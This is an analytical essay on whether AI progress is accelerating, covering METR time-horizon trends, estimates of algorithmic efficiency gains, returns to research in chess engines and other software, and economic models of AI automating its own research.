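METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person an hour. This scale has no fixed ceiling, because researchers can keep adding longer tasks.

METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and recalculated the doubling time as 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year, so the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the starting date. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the update, estimates growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027.

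In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This matters little for the trend, since horizons had doubled about eight times in two years and a 20% cut removes only a third of a doubling. More seriously, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by spring 2026. In the full title of a newer report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

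The time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

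This probably exaggerates the progress of 2024. In the original version of METR's data, which Epoch AI reproduces, the best horizon rose from about 9 minutes in November 2023 to 22 minutes in September 2024, all within the easy stretch. Beyond that stretch, it rose from 39 minutes in December 2024 to 162 minutes in November 2025, doubling about every five and a half months. That is only modestly faster than the original seven months.

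The human times are another source of uncertainty, because METR often had only a few people attempt each task, and sometimes nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included these uncertainties in the calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

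In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects that the test tasks are unrepresentative. Tests need problems that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Using data on how OpenAI's staff use AI on the company's own research tasks, he finds that the length of task AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but they are a reason to doubt that faster progress on tests means equally fast progress at work.

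### What this can show about narrow AI

General-purpose models are a limited proxy for narrow AI. Their developers can raise a model's score on an overall index by making it competent at more kinds of task, even if progress on each task is steady. Developers of a chess engine can't do this because the engine performs only one task.

Results for a single subject are more comparable, and progress on Epoch AI's mathematics index did accelerate. This suggests that progress in one area can speed up when developers concentrate on it and a computer can check the answers, because they can then train models by rewarding correct solutions. But developers were also spending far more on computing power, so the faster pace isn't evidence that accumulated advances had made progress easier.

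Some narrow systems had used this kind of training for years. For example, programs learned Go by playing against themselves, and the rules always determined which side had won. General-purpose models may have sped up partly by adopting a method already used in games. Transatlantic telephone cables similarly improved quickly while they caught up with lines on land. If so, chess and Go programs are unlikely to get a similar boost from this training.

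In 2015 Brundage described a common view among researchers that individual branches of AI were advancing rapidly, while systems that combined many abilities had made much less progress. Among today's general-purpose models, progress has sped up in mathematics but shown no detectable acceleration on WeirdML.

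## How much of the pace comes from more computing power and more researchers

If the extra computing power and researchers would have produced the faster progress of general-purpose models anyway, that progress is not evidence that advances build on one another.

### Separating better methods from faster machines

For some narrow programs, researchers can compare the gains from better software and faster hardware by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this with SAT solvers, which decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so the programs had improved about as much as the machines.

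*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment and similar results for linear programming, which finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Better algorithms made linear programming about 9 times faster between 2001 and 2020, or 50 times faster when some of the quantities had to be whole numbers. Computers became about 20 times faster over the same period.

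Swapping is less practical for neural networks because training a modern one on old hardware would take far too long. Researchers instead ask how much extra computation a better method is worth. If an old method needs 400 units of computation to reach a certain score and a new one needs 100, the new method is worth a fourfold increase in computation. A developer who uses 1,000 units with the new method has 4,000 units of "effective compute", the amount the old method would need to do equally well.

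Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained 15 published image-recognition models and found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's 2012 result with 1/44 of the computation, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. But Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the target score. Old methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more computation, which makes better methods look unimportant. Old methods may never reach a hard target, in which case better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

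Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted one statistical model to many image recognition systems, so they didn't have to choose a single target. According to Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25% to 70% of the gains to better algorithms, 30% to 55% to more computation and 10% to 30% to more data. These ranges are too wide to show which of the three mattered most.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

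Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models, which are general-purpose AI. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and scored them on how well they predicted standard collections of text. Their preferred formula is roughly:

loss = a / (N·e^(gt))^p + b / (D·e^(ht))^q

- Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.
- N is the size of the model and D is the amount of training text.
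- t is time in years.
- g and h are the rates at which better methods make a model of a given size, or a given amount of text, more effective.
- a, b, p and q are constants estimated from the data.

Training computation is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data, so better methods raise effective compute at the sum of the rates at which they raise effective model size and effective data. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. They also found that growth in computation contributed more to performance than better methods did.

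The formula keeps g and h constant, so it assumes that efficiency improves at a steady exponential rate. It can estimate the average pace but can't show whether the pace has risen.

Two other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares it with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about threefold from *Price of Progress* (2025). *Price of Progress* bases its figure on the falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

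Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, with very wide uncertainty, and describes its results as broadly consistent with earlier ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. At 60-fold a year, a developer could match a two-year-old model with one 3,600th of the computation, compared with about an eighth at 2.8-fold.

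Much of the difference comes from what each study counts. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and averaged over many ordinary models. MIRI included later training, which can greatly improve test scores, and drew its trend line through the models that used computation most efficiently. It also measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. Catching up is probably easier than leading, since developers can copy methods that worked and train small models on the output of larger ones.

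One reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in a forum argued that the figure is too high because developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, test questions may have leaked into the training data, and newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author replied that reasoning training is itself algorithmic progress, but accepted that it may make the comparison unfair if models make up for less computation in training by using more when answering.

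Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Researchers can reuse good data, as they reuse code, but developers can also pay for more of it. The growth in equivalent compute may therefore reflect a good deal of extra spending on data.

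### Which inventions made language models more efficient

The rate that Ho and colleagues estimated implies that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

In one experiment, researchers took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million adjustable connections, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. Rescaling the signals before each processing step instead of after it gave the largest gain, 1.87-fold. A better optimizer gave 1.67-fold, a newer way of representing word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output, 1.17-fold. Changing how the learning rate falls during training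 made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the switch to transformers from an older design, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together achieved only 7.9-fold, or 67% of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to testing a modern car's engine by replacing it with one from a Model T. The car might run worse than the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes.

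They then added published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a roughly 290-fold gap unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some inventions help large models much more than small ones. They tested this by training transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is an older design that processes text one piece at a time. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimated minimum of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest:

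- LSTM: excess loss ∝ (computation)^(−0.067)
- Transformer: excess loss ∝ (computation)^(−0.093)

The effect of this small difference in exponents grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. On the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017.

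Most later improvements to the transformer help small and large models by about the same percentage. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern parts with older versions, the exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089.

They identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale, a new way of dividing computation between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any additional computation on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little computation at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but wastes more and more as models grow.

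Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, these changes account for a 3,360-fold gain. The shares in the table use logarithms.

| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. The 3,360-fold gain is about 2.1-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues' figure is still 6.5 times larger. Better data, better ways of splitting text and many small inventions could account for the rest.

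The total is very uncertain because the budgets of 2023 were roughly 100,000 times larger than that of the largest of these experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the curve fixed to the measured result at one point. If the curve is not fixed, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in these calculations, so their large share is more reliable than the total.

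### How a bigger budget can look like a better method

If nobody had invented anything after the transformer, and developers had only trained larger versions of it, the design's efficiency would not have changed. But researchers comparing each year's model with an LSTM would still have seen the transformer's advantage grow, because that advantage increases with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate how quickly transformers with a mixture-of-experts design seem to improve, using an estimate that the computation behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Compared with LSTMs, the models seem to improve by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, they have a constant twofold advantage and so don't improve. If computing budgets grew tenfold a year instead, measured algorithmic progress relative to LSTMs would rise to about 120% a year, even without new ideas.

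Gundlach and colleagues' estimates also allow a rough division of the growth in effective compute. Larger budgets multiplied it by 4.1 a year and better methods by about 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, about 66% of the growth came directly from larger budgets, 30% from inventions that needed large budgets to show their full benefit, and only 4% from improvements that would have helped a small project just as much. This division excludes the gains they could not trace, but it suggests that accumulated small improvements contributed modestly to progress in language models. Their finding also supports Sutton's argument that general methods are most effective because they make good use of more computation.

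The 30% is due to the invention of the transformer and the spending together, since the same money would have bought much less progress without the transformer. This progress therefore wasn't purely a result of spending. But that doesn't show that one invention made the next easier, because a single invention whose value keeps rising with the budget can sustain rapid progress for years.

The difference in exponents is also open to doubt. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work that found little change in exponents between designs, although a study of speech did find that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less on LSTMs. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted held-out results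 almost as well as their preferred formula, so the historical data can't settle the question.

Growing budgets are a weaker explanation for catch-up progress, in which a newer model matches an older one with less computation. This happens at a smaller scale, where methods that depend on scale help less. If MIRI's estimate is even roughly right, developers have found large improvements since 2023, the last year that Gundlach and colleagues cover. However, these may include better data and the use of larger models' output. For the NanoGPT speedrun, which keeps the data and model size fixed, Hans Gundlach estimates progress of only about 1.6-fold a year.

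### What computing power and skilled researchers add

The estimates so far treat better methods as something that arrives with time, but researchers have to find them. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated an idea production function for two narrow tasks, image classification and object detection (finding and labelling the objects in a picture). It has separate exponents for computation and for researchers:

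dA/dt = B · (computation)^β · (human capital)^γ · A^φ

The study uses data from 151 models published between 2012 and 2021. It converts accuracy into odds, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as a rise from 9 to 19. It then measures each model's gain over the baselines researchers were using at the time.

Human capital, meaning the number and skill of the researchers, is hard to observe. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' records. The network had to compress those records into a single number, which served as the measure of human capital. This measure explained more than half of the variation in these outcomes, several times as much as simple counts of past papers or citations.

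The table gives their main estimates. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Task | Results used | Exponent on computation (β) | Exponent on human capital (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.111 (0.07 to 0.15) | 0.246 (0.08 to 0.41) |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.246 (0.04 to 0.45) | 0.352 (0.03 to 0.68) |
| Both together | 136 | 0.145 (0.10 to 0.19) | 0.278 (0.11 to 0.45) |

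More computation and more human capital both speed up progress, but with strongly diminishing returns. In the combined estimates, doubling computation raises the rate of progress by about 11%, and increasing computation tenfold raises it by 40%. Doubling human capital raises the rate by about 21%.

The estimates imply that a laboratory should spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on computing. This is well above the 20% that Douglas and Verstyuk took from figures for American research as a whole, so their equation may understate how much of AI's progress came from computing power.

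Besiroglu and colleagues assume a φ of 0.5 in their growth projections and do not estimate it. They compare models from the same year, when researchers could draw on roughly the same published knowledge, and use a separate constant for each year to absorb the effect of that knowledge. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of inputs, but it removes the information needed to tell whether accumulated advances speed up progress.

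Image recognition offers a hint, though. If the computation used by image classifiers had doubled every six months, as it did in leading AI systems, and accumulated advances had neither helped nor hindered the percentage rate of progress, the estimated exponent implies that progress would have become about 22% faster each year. Instead, the yearly fall in ImageNet errors shrank from 39% to 15%, which suggests that φ is below 1, even if mislabelled pictures explain part of the slowdown.

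The data on inputs are also weak. The computing figures cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it, and include only papers that gave enough detail to estimate the computation. Citations measure a researcher's reputation as well as skill.

### Returns to research in chess engines and other software

Erdil and colleagues do estimate φ, for Stockfish and four other fields of software. They report their results mainly as returns to research, r:

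r = λ / (1 − φ)

r is the settled growth rate from the idea production function divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is 1.5 and effort grows by 10% a year, improvement eventually settles at 15% a year. At fixed effort, progress accelerates only if φ is above 1, so an r above 1 doesn't by itself mean that progress accelerates.

Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a shared network of computers, and Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day. To measure output, they converted 255 measurements of the engine's rating into efficiency, treating a gain of 99 Elo points as equivalent to doubling the computation.

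The estimated values are 0.392 for λ and 0.524 for φ, which makes r 0.825. With testing held constant, each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency would take about 39% longer than the one before. Earlier work helps the developers make new advances, but not enough to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of testing gives a reliable r only once growth is steady. Here it gives 2.4 (55% a year divided by 23%), almost three times the full estimate. On the full estimate, increasing testing by 23% a year would eventually sustain efficiency gains of only about 19% a year. Stockfish's recent releases are at least consistent with a slowdown, since their gain of 40 points a year corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 32% a year.

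The estimates for the other fields are based on much less evidence. Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each field, and they measured effort by the number of people who had published on it. In the table, reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error, as in Atari games, and its efficiency is how much practice a program needs. The Stockfish intervals are calculated from standard errors.

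| Field | Period | Returns to research, r (90% interval) | φ (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.63) |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 0.02 (−3.05 to 0.78) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | −0.02 (−2.91 to 0.79) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 0.35 (−1.89 to 0.86) |
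| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | −0.29 (−3.95 to 0.75) |

Every interval for φ lies below 1, but for the last four fields an assumption guarantees this, so those four rows provide almost no evidence against the acceleration view. Erdil and colleagues combined their sparse data for these fields with a starting guess that allowed only values of φ below 1 and was centred on 0. The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning have hardly moved from 0. The four rows do provide some information about r.

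More data wouldn't necessarily help to estimate λ and φ separately. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady exponential rates, many combinations of the two fit equally well, and only r can be estimated. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, summarises these results as an r of about 1.25 for software. That r implies a φ of 0.2 if twice the effort produces twice the advances at any given moment (λ = 1), or 0.68 with the λ of 0.4 that *GATE* uses.

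Erdil and colleagues found the same problem in the figures that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. The data are consistent with this measure of effort having no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The Stockfish data largely rule out that possibility (p = 0.004), because the amount of testing varied more independently of the engine's progress.

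The Stockfish result is therefore the only one of the five that really tests the strong version of the acceleration view, and it is evidence against that view. A φ of 1 lies more than seven standard errors above the estimate. That margin assumes that the equation is right and that tests measure effort well, and neither is certain. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make testing look more productive than it is. The test count also leaves out the outside research on neural networks behind the jump in 2020. If total effort rose faster than testing did, further progress was probably harder than the estimate suggests.

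Records of progress in older algorithms go back further, but they don't include data on research effort. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), by Sherry and Thompson, covers more than 100 families of algorithms for standard problems in computer science. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known. Both rates fell in later decades, even though computer science grew much larger. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, and the easier discoveries may already have been made.

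METR's figures for the NanoGPT speedrun suggested a higher φ, of about 1, but the two results are compatible. The speedrun estimate covers only one doubling of training speed, which is too little for METR's rough figures to rule out a φ of 0.52. Stockfish became more than 100 times as efficient between 2013 and 2024, so the effect of rising difficulty would be much easier to detect.

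## Whether AI doing AI research changes the answer

The estimates so far describe research by people. If an AI system can do research, its developers can use it to help design its successor. Each advance then adds to the research effort as well as to the stock of knowledge, so progress might accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Sony, by contrast, couldn't use a better video recorder to help design the next one, so it could increase its research effort only by hiring engineers or giving them better tools.

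### When effort grows with the technology

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their combined effort grows in proportion to the stock of advances, A. This could happen if software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. A can then take the place of L in the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ · A^λ · A^φ = θ · A^(λ+φ)

The yearly growth rate is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1), so progress accelerates if λ + φ is above 1. If a fixed number of people did the research instead, φ alone would have to be above 1.

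| λ | φ | λ + φ | Change in doubling time, effort fixed | Change in doubling time, effort grows with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 62% longer | 7% longer |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 41% longer | 7% shorter |
| 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 39% longer | 6% longer |

The last row uses the estimates for Stockfish. If the developers' effort had grown in proportion to the engine's efficiency, progress would still have slowed, though only slightly.

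When φ is below 1, this condition holds exactly when r, the return to research, is above 1. So an r above 1 does mean progress accelerates once AI systems do all the research and their effort keeps pace with A.

Fast progress is not evidence that the condition holds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows this with a number, loosely modeled on one used for epidemics, that measures the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which further progress gets harder. Raising researchers' basic productivity can speed up progress without moving this number above 1. In the equation above, doubling θ doubles the growth rate but does not change the exponent.

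### Forethought's case that the condition may hold

Forethought argued in March 2025 that AI research may well meet the condition, even without more computing power. Its toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers.

If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, or four and a half months for four researchers, so progress is slowing down. But if the next doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

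Even a feedback loop that weakens over time could produce a burst of progress. Forethought guesses that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months. It also guesses that full automation might cut this to a month or two, because the computers that train a leading model could then run a huge number of copies of that model. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, but software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

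Forethought bases its value of r mainly on Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, which is about 1.4, though a value below 1 is also plausible. It also cites a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that suggested a value at least as high for language models. However, chess, the field with the best data, is the only one of the five with a central estimate below 1. Forethought acknowledges that the vision figures measure how efficiently people can train a system, whereas the toy model depends on how efficiently the finished system runs. It expects gains in capability, which the toy model ignores, to help make up for this difference.

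### Experiments need computers

The strongest objection is that researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and adding AI researchers doesn't add computing power. Suppose the λ of 0.6 in the table consists of 0.4 for researchers' thinking and 0.2 for experiments. If computing power stays fixed, only the 0.4 is part of the feedback loop. With φ at 0.5, the sum drops from 1.1 to 0.9, and progress slows down.

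This is also a reason to distrust estimates of r based on the number of researchers. Computing power in AI grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to additional researchers must have come from additional experiments. Experiments are a large part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

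The objection matters less if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how far it can, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, thinking and computing power are good substitutes, so the loop could keep going. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading systems, they are hardly substitutes. The conclusion therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough.

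Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of computers can run more experiments each year. This argument holds if researchers can keep testing ideas at the same scale, but it is weaker if the important inventions show their value only in very large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, better algorithms would stop improving AI systems until developers had more computing power to use them. They also suggest, more hopefully, that developers found methods suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing, and might otherwise have found different ones.

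### Narrow tools that improve their own field

Partial loops of this kind are much older than language models. Engineers have used software to lay out chips for decades, and faster chips run that software faster. But layout is only one part of making a better chip, and chip makers evidently still needed to keep raising their research effort to maintain their rate of improvement.

Automated search for algorithms has a similar limit. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini language models to write programs and tests them automatically, had sped up one routine in the training of Gemini models by 23%. The system was therefore improving the training of its own components, but total training time fell by only 1%. The routine must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could not save more than that.

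Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to come in "growth spurts". Suppose training has two equally expensive parts, and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and then making it free saves only another 5% of the original cost. Progress then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other part.

Some improvements are easier to find than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. A test on the NanoGPT speedrun fits this comparison. According to The Decoder, METR let six AI models work separately on the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000, and found that agents had made only small contributions so far. METR estimates that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, so $10,000 would have paid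 for a speedup of about 4%. Although the models were general-purpose, the task they worked on was narrow.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies' own figures show a steep rise in automated research during 2026. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

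The table adds figures from three other sources. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes polls and interviews with Anthropic's staff, Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI's spending, and Cunningham and colleagues quote the remaining two figures. These figures all originate with the companies or their employees.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
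|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research that Claude leads | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 1 (2024, as the base) | about 8 (spring 2026) |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity, compared with working without AI | about 6 times (with Claude Mythos 5) | about 12 times (with the best internal model) |
| OpenAI's daily AI spending per researcher | near $0 (February 2026) | about $600 (late August 2026) |
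| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding models | 1 (early 2026, as the base) | about 100 (July 2026) |

None of these figures measures the pace of progress. Twice as much code doesn't mean twice as many discoveries, and Anthropic could hand Claude a large share of its routine work without speeding up the hard parts. The last two rows measure inputs. Spending $600 a day on AI comes to about $150,000 over a researcher's working year, which is comparable to a salary. Some of the extra research effort therefore comes from larger budgets and not directly from better software.

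AI systems also show a few signs of better research skill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can rerun a published paper's code and confirm its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score 15 months later. However, reproducing a result is much easier than finding a new one.

### How strong the loop is

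Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn this kind of evidence into an estimate. AI systems don't yet do all the research, so their condition allows for the possibility that better models add less than proportionally to research effort:

r × (effort gained per point of capability) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and express both gains as logarithms. For the last term, they estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. With these values, the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

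Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much each point of AI capability raises productivity, so they make a rough calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was doubtful whether AI sped up programming at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They add that the gain per point has been rising.

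The conclusion depends a lot on the inputs. The next table applies their formula to two other estimates from their survey of the evidence. One is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and the other is that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. The salary estimate matters because the engineers were describing their own work, and faster engineers don't supply more computing power.

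| Assumptions | Strength of the loop (needs to exceed 1) |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| AI speeds up only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Both changes | 0.39 |

So the published estimate could be wrong in either direction, although the correction for salaries seems harder to avoid. In a separate research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they find no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck.

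Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his argument that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should bring a smaller speedup than the last, and that there was no sign that the overall rate of progress had risen. In his view, companies had automated much more of their work without making faster progress.

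The same post mentions an economic analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than before. Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, points out that AI went very quickly from failing at simple arithmetic to solving major mathematical problems, and he expects similarly fast progress in AI research because it also rewards persistence and trying many ideas. The comparison is less convincing where testing an idea requires a large training run, since checking a proof takes far less computing power.

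### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025, which is the best evidence against Naam's claim that the pace hadn't changed. METR also looked for the cause, using data on staffing and computing power and interviews with about 15 employees.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speedup. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speedup. By simple subtraction, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

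Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

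The size of the speedup is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Naam could therefore be roughly right about the industry as a whole but wrong about Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and the company's position on whether it had reached that point changed between August and November. In its August risk report, it said its models hadn't reached the threshold. In September, according to Zvi, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic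 said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress.

A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because the pace could rise once and then stay level. The only published hint of whether it would keep rising comes from staff estimates of their own productivity. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the acceleration would sustain itself if research effort doubled within about 4.5 points of capability, or about ten weeks at the recent pace of Anthropic's public models. The staff estimates doubled in a few months, which is close to that rate. But people tend to overestimate how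 much AI helps them, and a productive engineer still has to wait for experiments to finish.

### What automated research could do for narrow AI

In a narrow field, the AI that does the research has to come from outside the field. A stronger chess engine can't write the code for its next version, but a general-purpose model could write and test that code. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely in areas where a computer can check the results, such as software, games and mathematics, and many narrow systems work in these areas.

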